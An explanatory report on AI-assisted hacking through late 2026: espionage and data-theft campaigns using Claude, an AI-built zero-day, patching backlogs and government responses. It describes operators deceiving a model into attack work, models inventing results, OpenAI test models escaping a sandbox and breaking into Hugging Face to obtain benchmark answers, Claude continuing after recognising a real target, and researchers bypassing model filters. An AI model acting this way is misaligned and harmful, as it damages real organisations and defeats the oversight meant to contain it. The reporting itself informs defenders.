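Attackers were using AI to break into real organisations at least seven months before Clark spoke. By August 2026, spies and criminals had used it to steal government emails and millions of payment card records. It is harder to show that AI found or exploited flaws that the attackers could not have handled themselves. Published figures also do not yet measure how much AI has added to the total damage from hacking.

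Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can read the requests people send to their models. Claude appears in many of the known cases because Anthropic has published detailed accounts of misuse, not necessarily because attackers prefer it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the operation to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The group did not break into any US federal systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries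 and Regulators*.

The operators deceived Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking to attacking, when to use stolen passwords and what data to keep. PYMNTS reported that their instructions were often as short as "Yes, continue".

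Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a company's database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. People accounted for only 3% to 5% of the time in these two examples. Anthropic estimated their share of the whole campaign at 10% to 20%, perhaps because choosing targets and setting up the operation took longer. People had more control than their share of the work suggests, since they decided in those few minutes whom the group attacked and what it stole.

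The campaign is better evidence of automation than of new hacking skill. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, existing security tools, which Claude operated at a speed no human team could match. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all its results.

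Outsiders could not check much of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other security companies could look for on their customers' networks. It also used the report to recommend AI, which it sells, for defence. But Anthropic's admission about invented results adds credibility to the account, because the admission does not make its product look good.

### What banned accounts show

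In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malicious software or otherwise prepare an attack, according to a summary by AESOP Academy (2026). The share of accounts that Anthropic considered medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% over the year. Attackers used Claude less for deceptive emails and more for exploring systems they had already entered.

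This shows that attackers do use AI, but not what proportion of them do, because everyone in the sample was using Claude. The 832 accounts were only some of those banned in that period, and Anthropic chose them because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' methods. An attacker who runs a long operation leaves more detail than someone who asks two questions and gives up, so the sample probably contains too many serious cases. The rise in risk could also partly reflect better detection by Anthropic.

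### Spies and data thieves in 2026

The most detailed cases are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on 10 September. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some may have begun before Clark's speech.

One was a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's evidence was consistent with public reports linking the group behind it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It took over the WhatsApp accounts of former senior Ukrainian officials. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million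 companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

The group used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also kept its malicious software ahead of security products as their detection improved. This threatens a common form of defence, which usually makes an attacker's work harder each time defenders learn to spot one of its tools. Anthropic said attackers could now outpace such detection "at least in theory".

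A second set of cases involved criminals whom Anthropic suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic did not name the victims.

| Victim | Reported damage |
|---|---|
| Technology provider | Over a terabyte stolen, including millions of payment card records |
| Airline | Access to systems holding tens of millions of passenger records |
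| Energy company | Criminals claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers |
| Business software provider | Data stolen from about 200 of its customer organisations |
| Another business software provider | Data stolen from thousands of its customer organisations |

The claim about car chargers came from the criminals, who wanted money and so had a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's evidence about speed is stronger. In one case the criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

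Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop summarised this as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The two largest sets of cases only partly support the conclusion, because Russian intelligence already had skilled hackers and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. A better example is a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access to AI to run a campaign against several victims, but the claim that such a campaign would have needed a skilled team a year earlier is Anthropic's own judgement.

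As far as Anthropic could tell, none of these hackers used Mythos or Fable. They used its ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and one operator's confirmed break-ins mostly began with stolen login details rather than a newly discovered flaw. Anthropic's restrictions on its strongest models may have worked, but criminals evidently did not need those models to do serious damage. The company argued that commentators worry too much about AI producing exploits in bulk and too little about how it speeds up every other stage of an attack. Its findings provide little evidence about GLM-5.3, whose weights were released only in the last days of August.

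### A zero-day built with AI

The best evidence that criminals have used AI to build an exploit for an unknown flaw (a zero-day) came from Google. On 11 May 2026, four weeks after Clark's speech, the company's threat researchers reported an exploit that they believed a criminal group had developed with AI, the first they had identified. The flaw was in a widely used open-source tool for managing computer systems, and it let an attacker get past the second check that many services require after a password, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026).

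The group planned to attack many targets at once. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* said in its headline that Google had stopped the attack before it started. Google said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. Neither account reports any victims.

The case shows that within a month of Clark's warning, at least one criminal group probably had both of the skills he was worried about, though the case involved only one flaw. It doesn't show that the criminals would have failed without AI, since human hackers were finding and exploiting zero-days long before 2026. It also doesn't show whether the exploit required a model as strong as Mythos, because Google did not identify the model, though it did not think it was its own model, Gemini.

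### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much clearer case of AI exploiting unknown flaws did not involve a criminal. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. The intruder spread through several groups of machines over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several of the company's login credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its publicly downloadable AI models.

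The company did not know who was responsible and reported the break-in to the police. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the break-in as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

A day later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, with the usual filters off and the models less inclined to refuse. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a zero-day in the software that connected the test environment to the outside and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and broke in to get them, using stolen credentials and further zero-days. OpenAI later found that the models had also entered four accounts on other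 services during the incident.

This goes further than any simulated attack. The models did not have the source code of the systems they attacked, and Hugging Face had monitoring and security staff, which AISI's test networks lacked. The company detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after the models had reached its internal data.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argued that the outcome still depended on long-established security basics. He is right that no criminal had access to these models in this form, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. But good containment at OpenAI doesn't protect people from an equally skilled open-weight model.

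### Accidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected.

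In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. The third model, a research prototype, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

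These break-ins needed much less skill than the one at Hugging Face. Claude mostly exploited weak passwords and systems that required no password, and it used no complex vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found only one more case of similar severity, from January 2026.

AISI had a similar problem when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is not comparable with the rate of about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review, because that review counted every run in which Claude might have got online and looked only for break-ins.

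On 9 October, Anthropic published more cases from its tests and everyday internal use, some of them on US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models using a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

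The accidental break-ins during Anthropic's tests should not count as criminal attacks. An attacker picks a victim, hides, and uses what he steals. Nobody had chosen these organisations as victims, and Anthropic could stop the tests, notify those affected and hand over records of what the model had done. The accidents still show that some real systems take little skill to break into. An attacker could deliberately give a model the same kind of task, although Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three break-ins it disclosed in July.

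### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In October, a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral, which was founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, told Anthropic that the agents had found a way in after less than 12 hours. They exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales, and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace chats on Slack, according to Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which summarised reporting by The Washington Post.

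Anthropic confirmed the entry but said customers' conversations with Claude, its source code and its model weights were safe. It said the agents had reached only limited information in its IT, sales and human resources systems. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security.

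Both companies have an interest in how the story sounds, because a startup gains attention from breaking into a famous AI company and the AI company wants to reassure its customers. But they agree that AI agents got into a real company with working defences and saw confidential material. It is unclear how much Cathedral's staff helped the agents, so we can't tell from the 12 hours how long a criminal with the same tools would need. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, pointed to a weakness that has little to do with AI, saying that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone.

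### Why it is hard to tell when AI was involved

The source of the Hugging Face intrusion was a mystery for five days, and it was identified only because OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face could tell from its log of more than 17,000 events that software agents were responsible. It could not tell which model the agents used, or whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or downloaded an open model. It also assumed the intruder was an ordinary attacker, when the cause was a test that had gone wrong.

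A victim sees the commands that arrive on its machines, and a command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Unusual speed can suggest automation, but hackers used automated tools long before AI models could help them. An AI company sees the requests and answers only for its own models, and no AI company sees them when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Even when a company can trace requests to an account, the account's owner may not be the attacker. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations with AI.

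Many intrusions also go unnoticed. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered by accident, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic did not find the January case until August, although it had a complete record of what the model had done. Criminals do not share such records, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to publicise it.

Published cases are therefore a minimum count. Anthropic said its September examples were the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Attackers could be using AI widely even though few cases are public, but those cases don't prove it. Because the evidence is incomplete, people can also blame AI for attacks that didn't involve it.

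### Has hacking done more damage?

One of the few broad measures is how quickly attackers use known flaws. CrowdStrike, a large security company, reported in the summer of 2026 that attackers had used 88% of known flaws within two days, according to The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises*. The percentage presumably covers only the flaws that CrowdStrike saw attackers use, since most published flaws are never used. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks.

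If the figure is right, an organisation that takes a week to install a patch is usually too late for the flaws that attackers use. But the figure does not measure how many attacks succeed. Suppose attackers used 100 flaws in one year, 50 of them within two days, and 60 flaws the next year, 53 of them within two days. The share used within two days would rise from 50% to 88% even though attackers used 40% fewer flaws. Epoch AI's count of published vulnerabilities, which rose sharply after April, does not measure successful attacks either, because it includes flaws whether or not anyone attacked them.

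Counting losses would come closer to measuring harm, but it would still include thefts that would have happened without AI. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before AI agents did most of the work. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare similar attackers with and without it, and they can't recruit criminals for such a study. Anthropic tries to estimate the difference case by case, looking at how much faster, wider and deeper AI made each attack, but it has to guess what the attacker would have achieved without AI.

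AI has probably increased the damage in some cases, because a group that can empty a company's databases within hours has time to attack more companies. Defenders have become faster too. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then to reconstruct what the agents had done. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

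## Are software flaws being fixed as fast as AI finds them?

Flaws in open-source software are not being fixed as fast as AI finds them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Companies that search their own code have done better. AI has made finding flaws much quicker, but people still have to check, report and fix each one, then install the fix.

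### From discovery to installation

After a model finds a suspected flaw, someone has to check that it is real. Anthropic uses six outside security firms to reproduce the problem, judge how severe it is and write a report for the program's maintainers, who look after its code and decide what goes into it. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix the flaw, usually 90 days, before publishing the details. The maintainers have to understand the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, test it and release it.

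Users still have to install the patch, which can be slow when the flawed software is built into other products. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Anthropic says wolfSSL's developers have fixed it, but a device that contains the library remains at risk until its manufacturer issues an update and its owner installs it.

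Attackers gain from a delay at any stage. Before a patch exists, someone else may find the same flaw. Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see which code was faulty. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Google said in November that attackers were using language models to do this. According to CrowdStrike, most of the known flaws that attackers use come under attack within two days.

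### Anthropic's figures for May

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. It rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity.

The security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious. If the unchecked flaws were like the checked ones, the total number of serious flaws would be

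6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

This is how Anthropic arrived at its estimate of nearly 3,900. The estimate may be too high, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most severe, so the unchecked ones may be milder. But it also leaves out any serious flaws among the roughly 16,800 that Mythos rated medium or low.

Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws, so some of the delay came before maintainers knew about the problems.

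Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90-day period, so more patches would follow. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Mythos was also adding work to an "already-overloaded" system, which was a real problem.

The company also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that somebody has patched. If a maintainer fixes one flaw in two weeks and leaves nine others untouched, the average is still two weeks.

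### Companies and volunteers

Mozilla has fixed the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities it found with Mythos. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The roughly 50 Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed.

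Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool Anthropic sells to companies, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic explained that these companies were mostly fixing their own code. A company can tell its paid programmers to drop other work, and it doesn't need to persuade an outsider that the flaw matters. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an "issue" can be much smaller than a vulnerability in a widely used program.

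Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they could design patches. They also receive many worthless reports written with AI. *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that curl ended its public bug bounty program after unverified AI reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers have to read a report to know whether it is any good, so bad reports delay fixes for real flaws.

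Anthropic tries to reduce this burden by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, and by including a suggested patch where it can, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. In August it announced $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). The credits pay for the use of Claude, which can draft and test patches, but they don't pay volunteers to review them. Claude Security still requires a person to approve every patch, which is sensible because a bad patch can break a program or add a new flaw.

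### The backlog by November

The May totals for flaws of all severities come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that recorded the figures on Anthropic's public dashboard. The November totals come from the dashboard itself and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
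|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 23 weeks, the share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week in that time, and maintainers patched about 23 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

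Anthropic's first explanation was that many patches would arrive once the 90 days had passed. By November, more than five months had passed since the May count, but even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those. The real share must be lower, since some of the patches were for later reports. Anthropic may still be missing unannounced patches, but it would have to be missing a great many for this to explain most of the gap.

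Checking remains slow too. The dashboard listed 37,966 suspected flaws in November, up from 23,019 in May, but the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376. They judged 6,009 of those to be real. Of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, only 1,862 had gone through this review. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 without it, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. This gets reports out sooner but leaves maintainers to weed out false alarms. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports in all.

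A flaw counts as patched once the software's maintainers release a fix. The dashboard does not show how many users have installed the fix, so the 629 patched flaws may still be present on many machines.

### VulnCheck's audit

In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

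Garrity also calculated that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of the 26,153 flaws Anthropic had found. That percentage understates the maintainers' response, because nobody had told them about most of those flaws. They had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 flaws the ledger listed as reported.

His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. These flaws may not be typical, because maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory. But the difference is large, and a maintainer who receives too many "critical" reports may stop treating the label as urgent. Anthropic's estimate of nearly 3,900 uses the security firms' ratings, so it would fall if the maintainers' stricter ratings proved right more generally.

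The ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the reviewed flaws were real. Anthropic does not appear to have answered him directly, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one, so a withdrawn flaw is not necessarily a false alarm. The company counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The percentage therefore shows how often the security firms agreed with Claude rather than how often a maintainer learned something useful.

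Garrity was right to suspect the counts. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after finding that many were duplicates of its own findings. Anthropic did not explain the gap between 421 and 202 in its notes. The ledger may have been out of date, since Anthropic had updated it only twice.

### Shorter deadlines

The 90-day deadline assumes that a secret flaw will probably stay secret for three months. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone else finds it. The chance that this happens within three months is

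1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If better AI models raise the monthly chance that someone else finds the same flaw to 30%, the chance over three months rises to about 66%. Keeping the flaw secret for 90 days then mostly benefits whoever finds it second.

Nobody has published how often separate teams find the same flaw, but there are signs that it is common. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier review of the ledger, VulnCheck noted that AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

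On 16 November, Anthropic announced that it would cut its deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the rising rate of rediscovery as the reason. Flaws that attackers are already using still have a separate deadline of seven days.

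Anthropic was still holding reports of serious flaws that had passed the old 90-day deadline, and it gave the software's maintainers 30 more days. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) points out that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. A shorter deadline may persuade a large company to prioritize a repair, but a volunteer with no spare time may miss it, and attackers can then read about a flaw that has no patch.

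Under the policy, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure. Users also benefit from learning about an unpatched flaw, because they can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. But the new deadlines make sense only if other people are finding the same flaws, and Anthropic could strengthen its case by publishing how often that happens.

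### The flaws in PHP

In October, two flaws in PHP strained every stage of the process. PHP is a free programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites, including Wikipedia and many government sites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password.

PHP's security team had known since at least 2024 about the flaws that researchers using AI found again in 2026. The team had considered several repairs, but each had drawbacks and nobody saw a practical way to exploit the flaws, so work stalled. The PHP Foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making and lack of resources, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026). OpenAI said it had led a coalition that worked on PHP's vulnerabilities for two months, and the security company Wiz found the flaws independently.

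PHP released patches on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to use the flaws began four days earlier. Many organisations took their websites offline while they made repairs, which disrupted government services in Britain, Finland and Japan.

In the first few days, up to 25 October, the security company CrowdSec saw 1,187 internet addresses try to use the flaws. It saw no mass exploitation, because no public exploit yet worked reliably on an ordinary PHP set-up (CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026)). CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, so it had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

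PHP's developers had known about the problem for two years, so finding it was not what delayed the fix. They fixed it after AI made the danger clear and other organisations sent help. Reports alone would probably have achieved less.

### The November outages

Hurried patching can also disrupt systems. On 17 November, the internal network that the NSA uses for classified messages went down, and the disruption lasted three days. According to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026), Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after staff patched PHP. The NSA described the event as a temporary problem during routine maintenance and said its most important capabilities kept working.

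The NSA's trouble came amid a series of failures elsewhere. Microsoft's email and office services had failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and several Apple services failed the next day.

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that a cyberattack caused any of these outages. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that an attacker did break into an unclassified CIA system, but in a separate incident.

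Of the recent outages, only the NSA's has been publicly linked to patching flaws that AI helped find, so it would be wrong to blame them all on AI. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. It said AI was not the cause, but did not say whether the fix was for security. Still, former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can make systems more likely to fail (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

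On the day the NSA's network failed, US authorities called on organisations to install another urgent patch, this time for Java, after the startup Calif had used AI to help find a flaw in it. Administrators can test a patch before installing it to reduce the risk that it takes down the system it is meant to protect, but the flaw stays open while they test.

### Who wins in the long run?

Defenders may have an advantage because they can use the same models earlier than attackers can. A company can search its code for flaws before releasing it, while an attacker has to wait for the release. Each repair also protects everyone who installs it, and thorough searching should eventually leave few easily found flaws in a program. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners already use Mythos to write patches and check new code, and Anthropic hopes for "a permanent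 advantage for defenders".

AI may also help to rule out some flaws altogether. Part of the $35 million in credits that Anthropic announced in August is for making open-source programs resistant to whole classes of attack. One possible method is a machine-checkable proof that the code has a certain property. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years; those for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI models that can write proofs could greatly reduce that work.

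A test shows only that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. A program that reads two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, too many to test. A proof shows by logic that a stated property holds for every input it covers, and a separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

The proof covers only the stated property. It might show that a software library cannot crash with a memory error as long as the input stays below a set size. It wouldn't show that a larger program using the library is safe, and it couldn't stop an intruder who has stolen a password. But if AI makes proofs easy enough to produce, developers could protect the most important code against whole types of flaw without waiting for someone to find each flaw.

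The more pessimistic argument is that some software is repaired late or never. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP's developers released no official fix for versions 8.1 and older. Many servers still run outdated versions. Medical devices and industrial control systems often go months or years between updates. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, their operators may need a regulator to approve a change, and stopping the equipment can be expensive or dangerous. An attacker with a good AI model can search these systems for flaws as easily as a defender can.

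AI may also help attackers more than defenders for now. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. Unlike an exploit, which has to work only once, a patch has to close the flaw on every system without breaking anything.

The two arguments mostly concern different software. A browser that updates itself may well become safer than ever, since Mozilla can fix hundreds of flaws and send the fixes to most users automatically. A hospital scanner running ten-year-old software gets none of that benefit. Defenders could therefore win in well-maintained software and still lose often elsewhere, and the patching figures up to November give little reason to expect poorly maintained software to catch up soon.

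### What ordinary organisations can do

Most of the official advice is old, but it is more valuable now because much of it still helps when a patch is late or doesn't exist.

Before an organisation can patch its software, it needs to know what it has, including the components inside the products it buys. During the PHP emergency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to find their PHP systems and start with those that face the internet (EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026)). Anyone can try to attack those systems, while an attacker usually has to break in before reaching the others. In its own advisory, the PHP project told people who couldn't patch immediately to shut down their sites.

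Anthropic advises organisations to spend less time testing and installing patches. An organisation can still try a patch on a few unimportant machines for some hours, which would catch some of the failures that a rushed installation causes, and keep a way to undo it. Organisations should replace software that no longer receives patches, or at least disconnect it from the internet.

Anthropic also points to the controls that NIST and Britain's NCSC recommend. One is *multi-factor authentication*, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone. It would make stolen passwords much less useful, and one of the criminals in Anthropic's September report got in mostly with stolen login details. It is not a complete defence, since the exploit Google reported in May was designed to get past this check.

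Defenders can also change insecure default settings and turn off unused services. Attackers can't exploit a flaw in a service that is switched off, even if no patch exists.

For equipment that cannot be patched quickly, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends separating it from the rest of the network and giving each account only the access it needs. An intruder who takes over one office computer then can't easily move on to a hospital's scanners or a factory's controls. Each barrier is also another place where an AI model can get stuck, as models often did in AISI's simulated attacks.

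Organisations should also keep detailed logs and have a person or software monitor them. Logs can reveal an intruder before the theft is complete, though they do not keep anyone out. Afterwards, they show which systems the intruder reached, so staff know which passwords to change.

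## What have governments and AI companies done in response?

Since April 2026, AI companies have made most of the decisions about who can use the strongest hacking models. Governments have issued warnings and asked to see new models early. In one case, in June, the US government forced Anthropic to restrict two models so abruptly that the company switched them off. At the time, the government was fighting Anthropic in court, and several of its agencies wanted to use Mythos.

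### Talks during a lawsuit

Semafor reported that by the day of Clark's speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had summoned the leaders of American banks to discuss what Mythos meant for financial security, and British banking regulators had done the same.

Anthropic was also talking to the White House, even though it was suing the government. The dispute began because the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of defence work.

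Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the early rulings conflicted. As a result, Anthropic could not sell to the Pentagon in April, and contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work, but other agencies could still use it, according to MeriTalk.

Those agencies had a strong reason to do so. The Departments of Energy and the Treasury help protect the power grid and the financial system, and Mythos could show them where companies and local governments were open to attack. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, one administration official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models. Another accused the company of "fear tactics" and complained that it was successfully using Mythos to win friends in the government.

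Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon fight separate from the company's dealings with other departments, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Clark had also treated them as separate in Washington, where he called the fight a "narrow contracting dispute" and said the government had to know what the models could do. The hostile official was right that Mythos had improved Anthropic's position, but the agencies wanted the model for their own defensive work and would have had little use for it if the warning had been unfounded.

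In late August, a federal judge in California found that one of the two designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, but Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

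### The June shutdown

On 2 June, the White House released an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced AI models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before a release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order did not create a licensing system, which David Sacks had opposed because he thought the biggest companies would come to control it.

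Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic anyway. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it.

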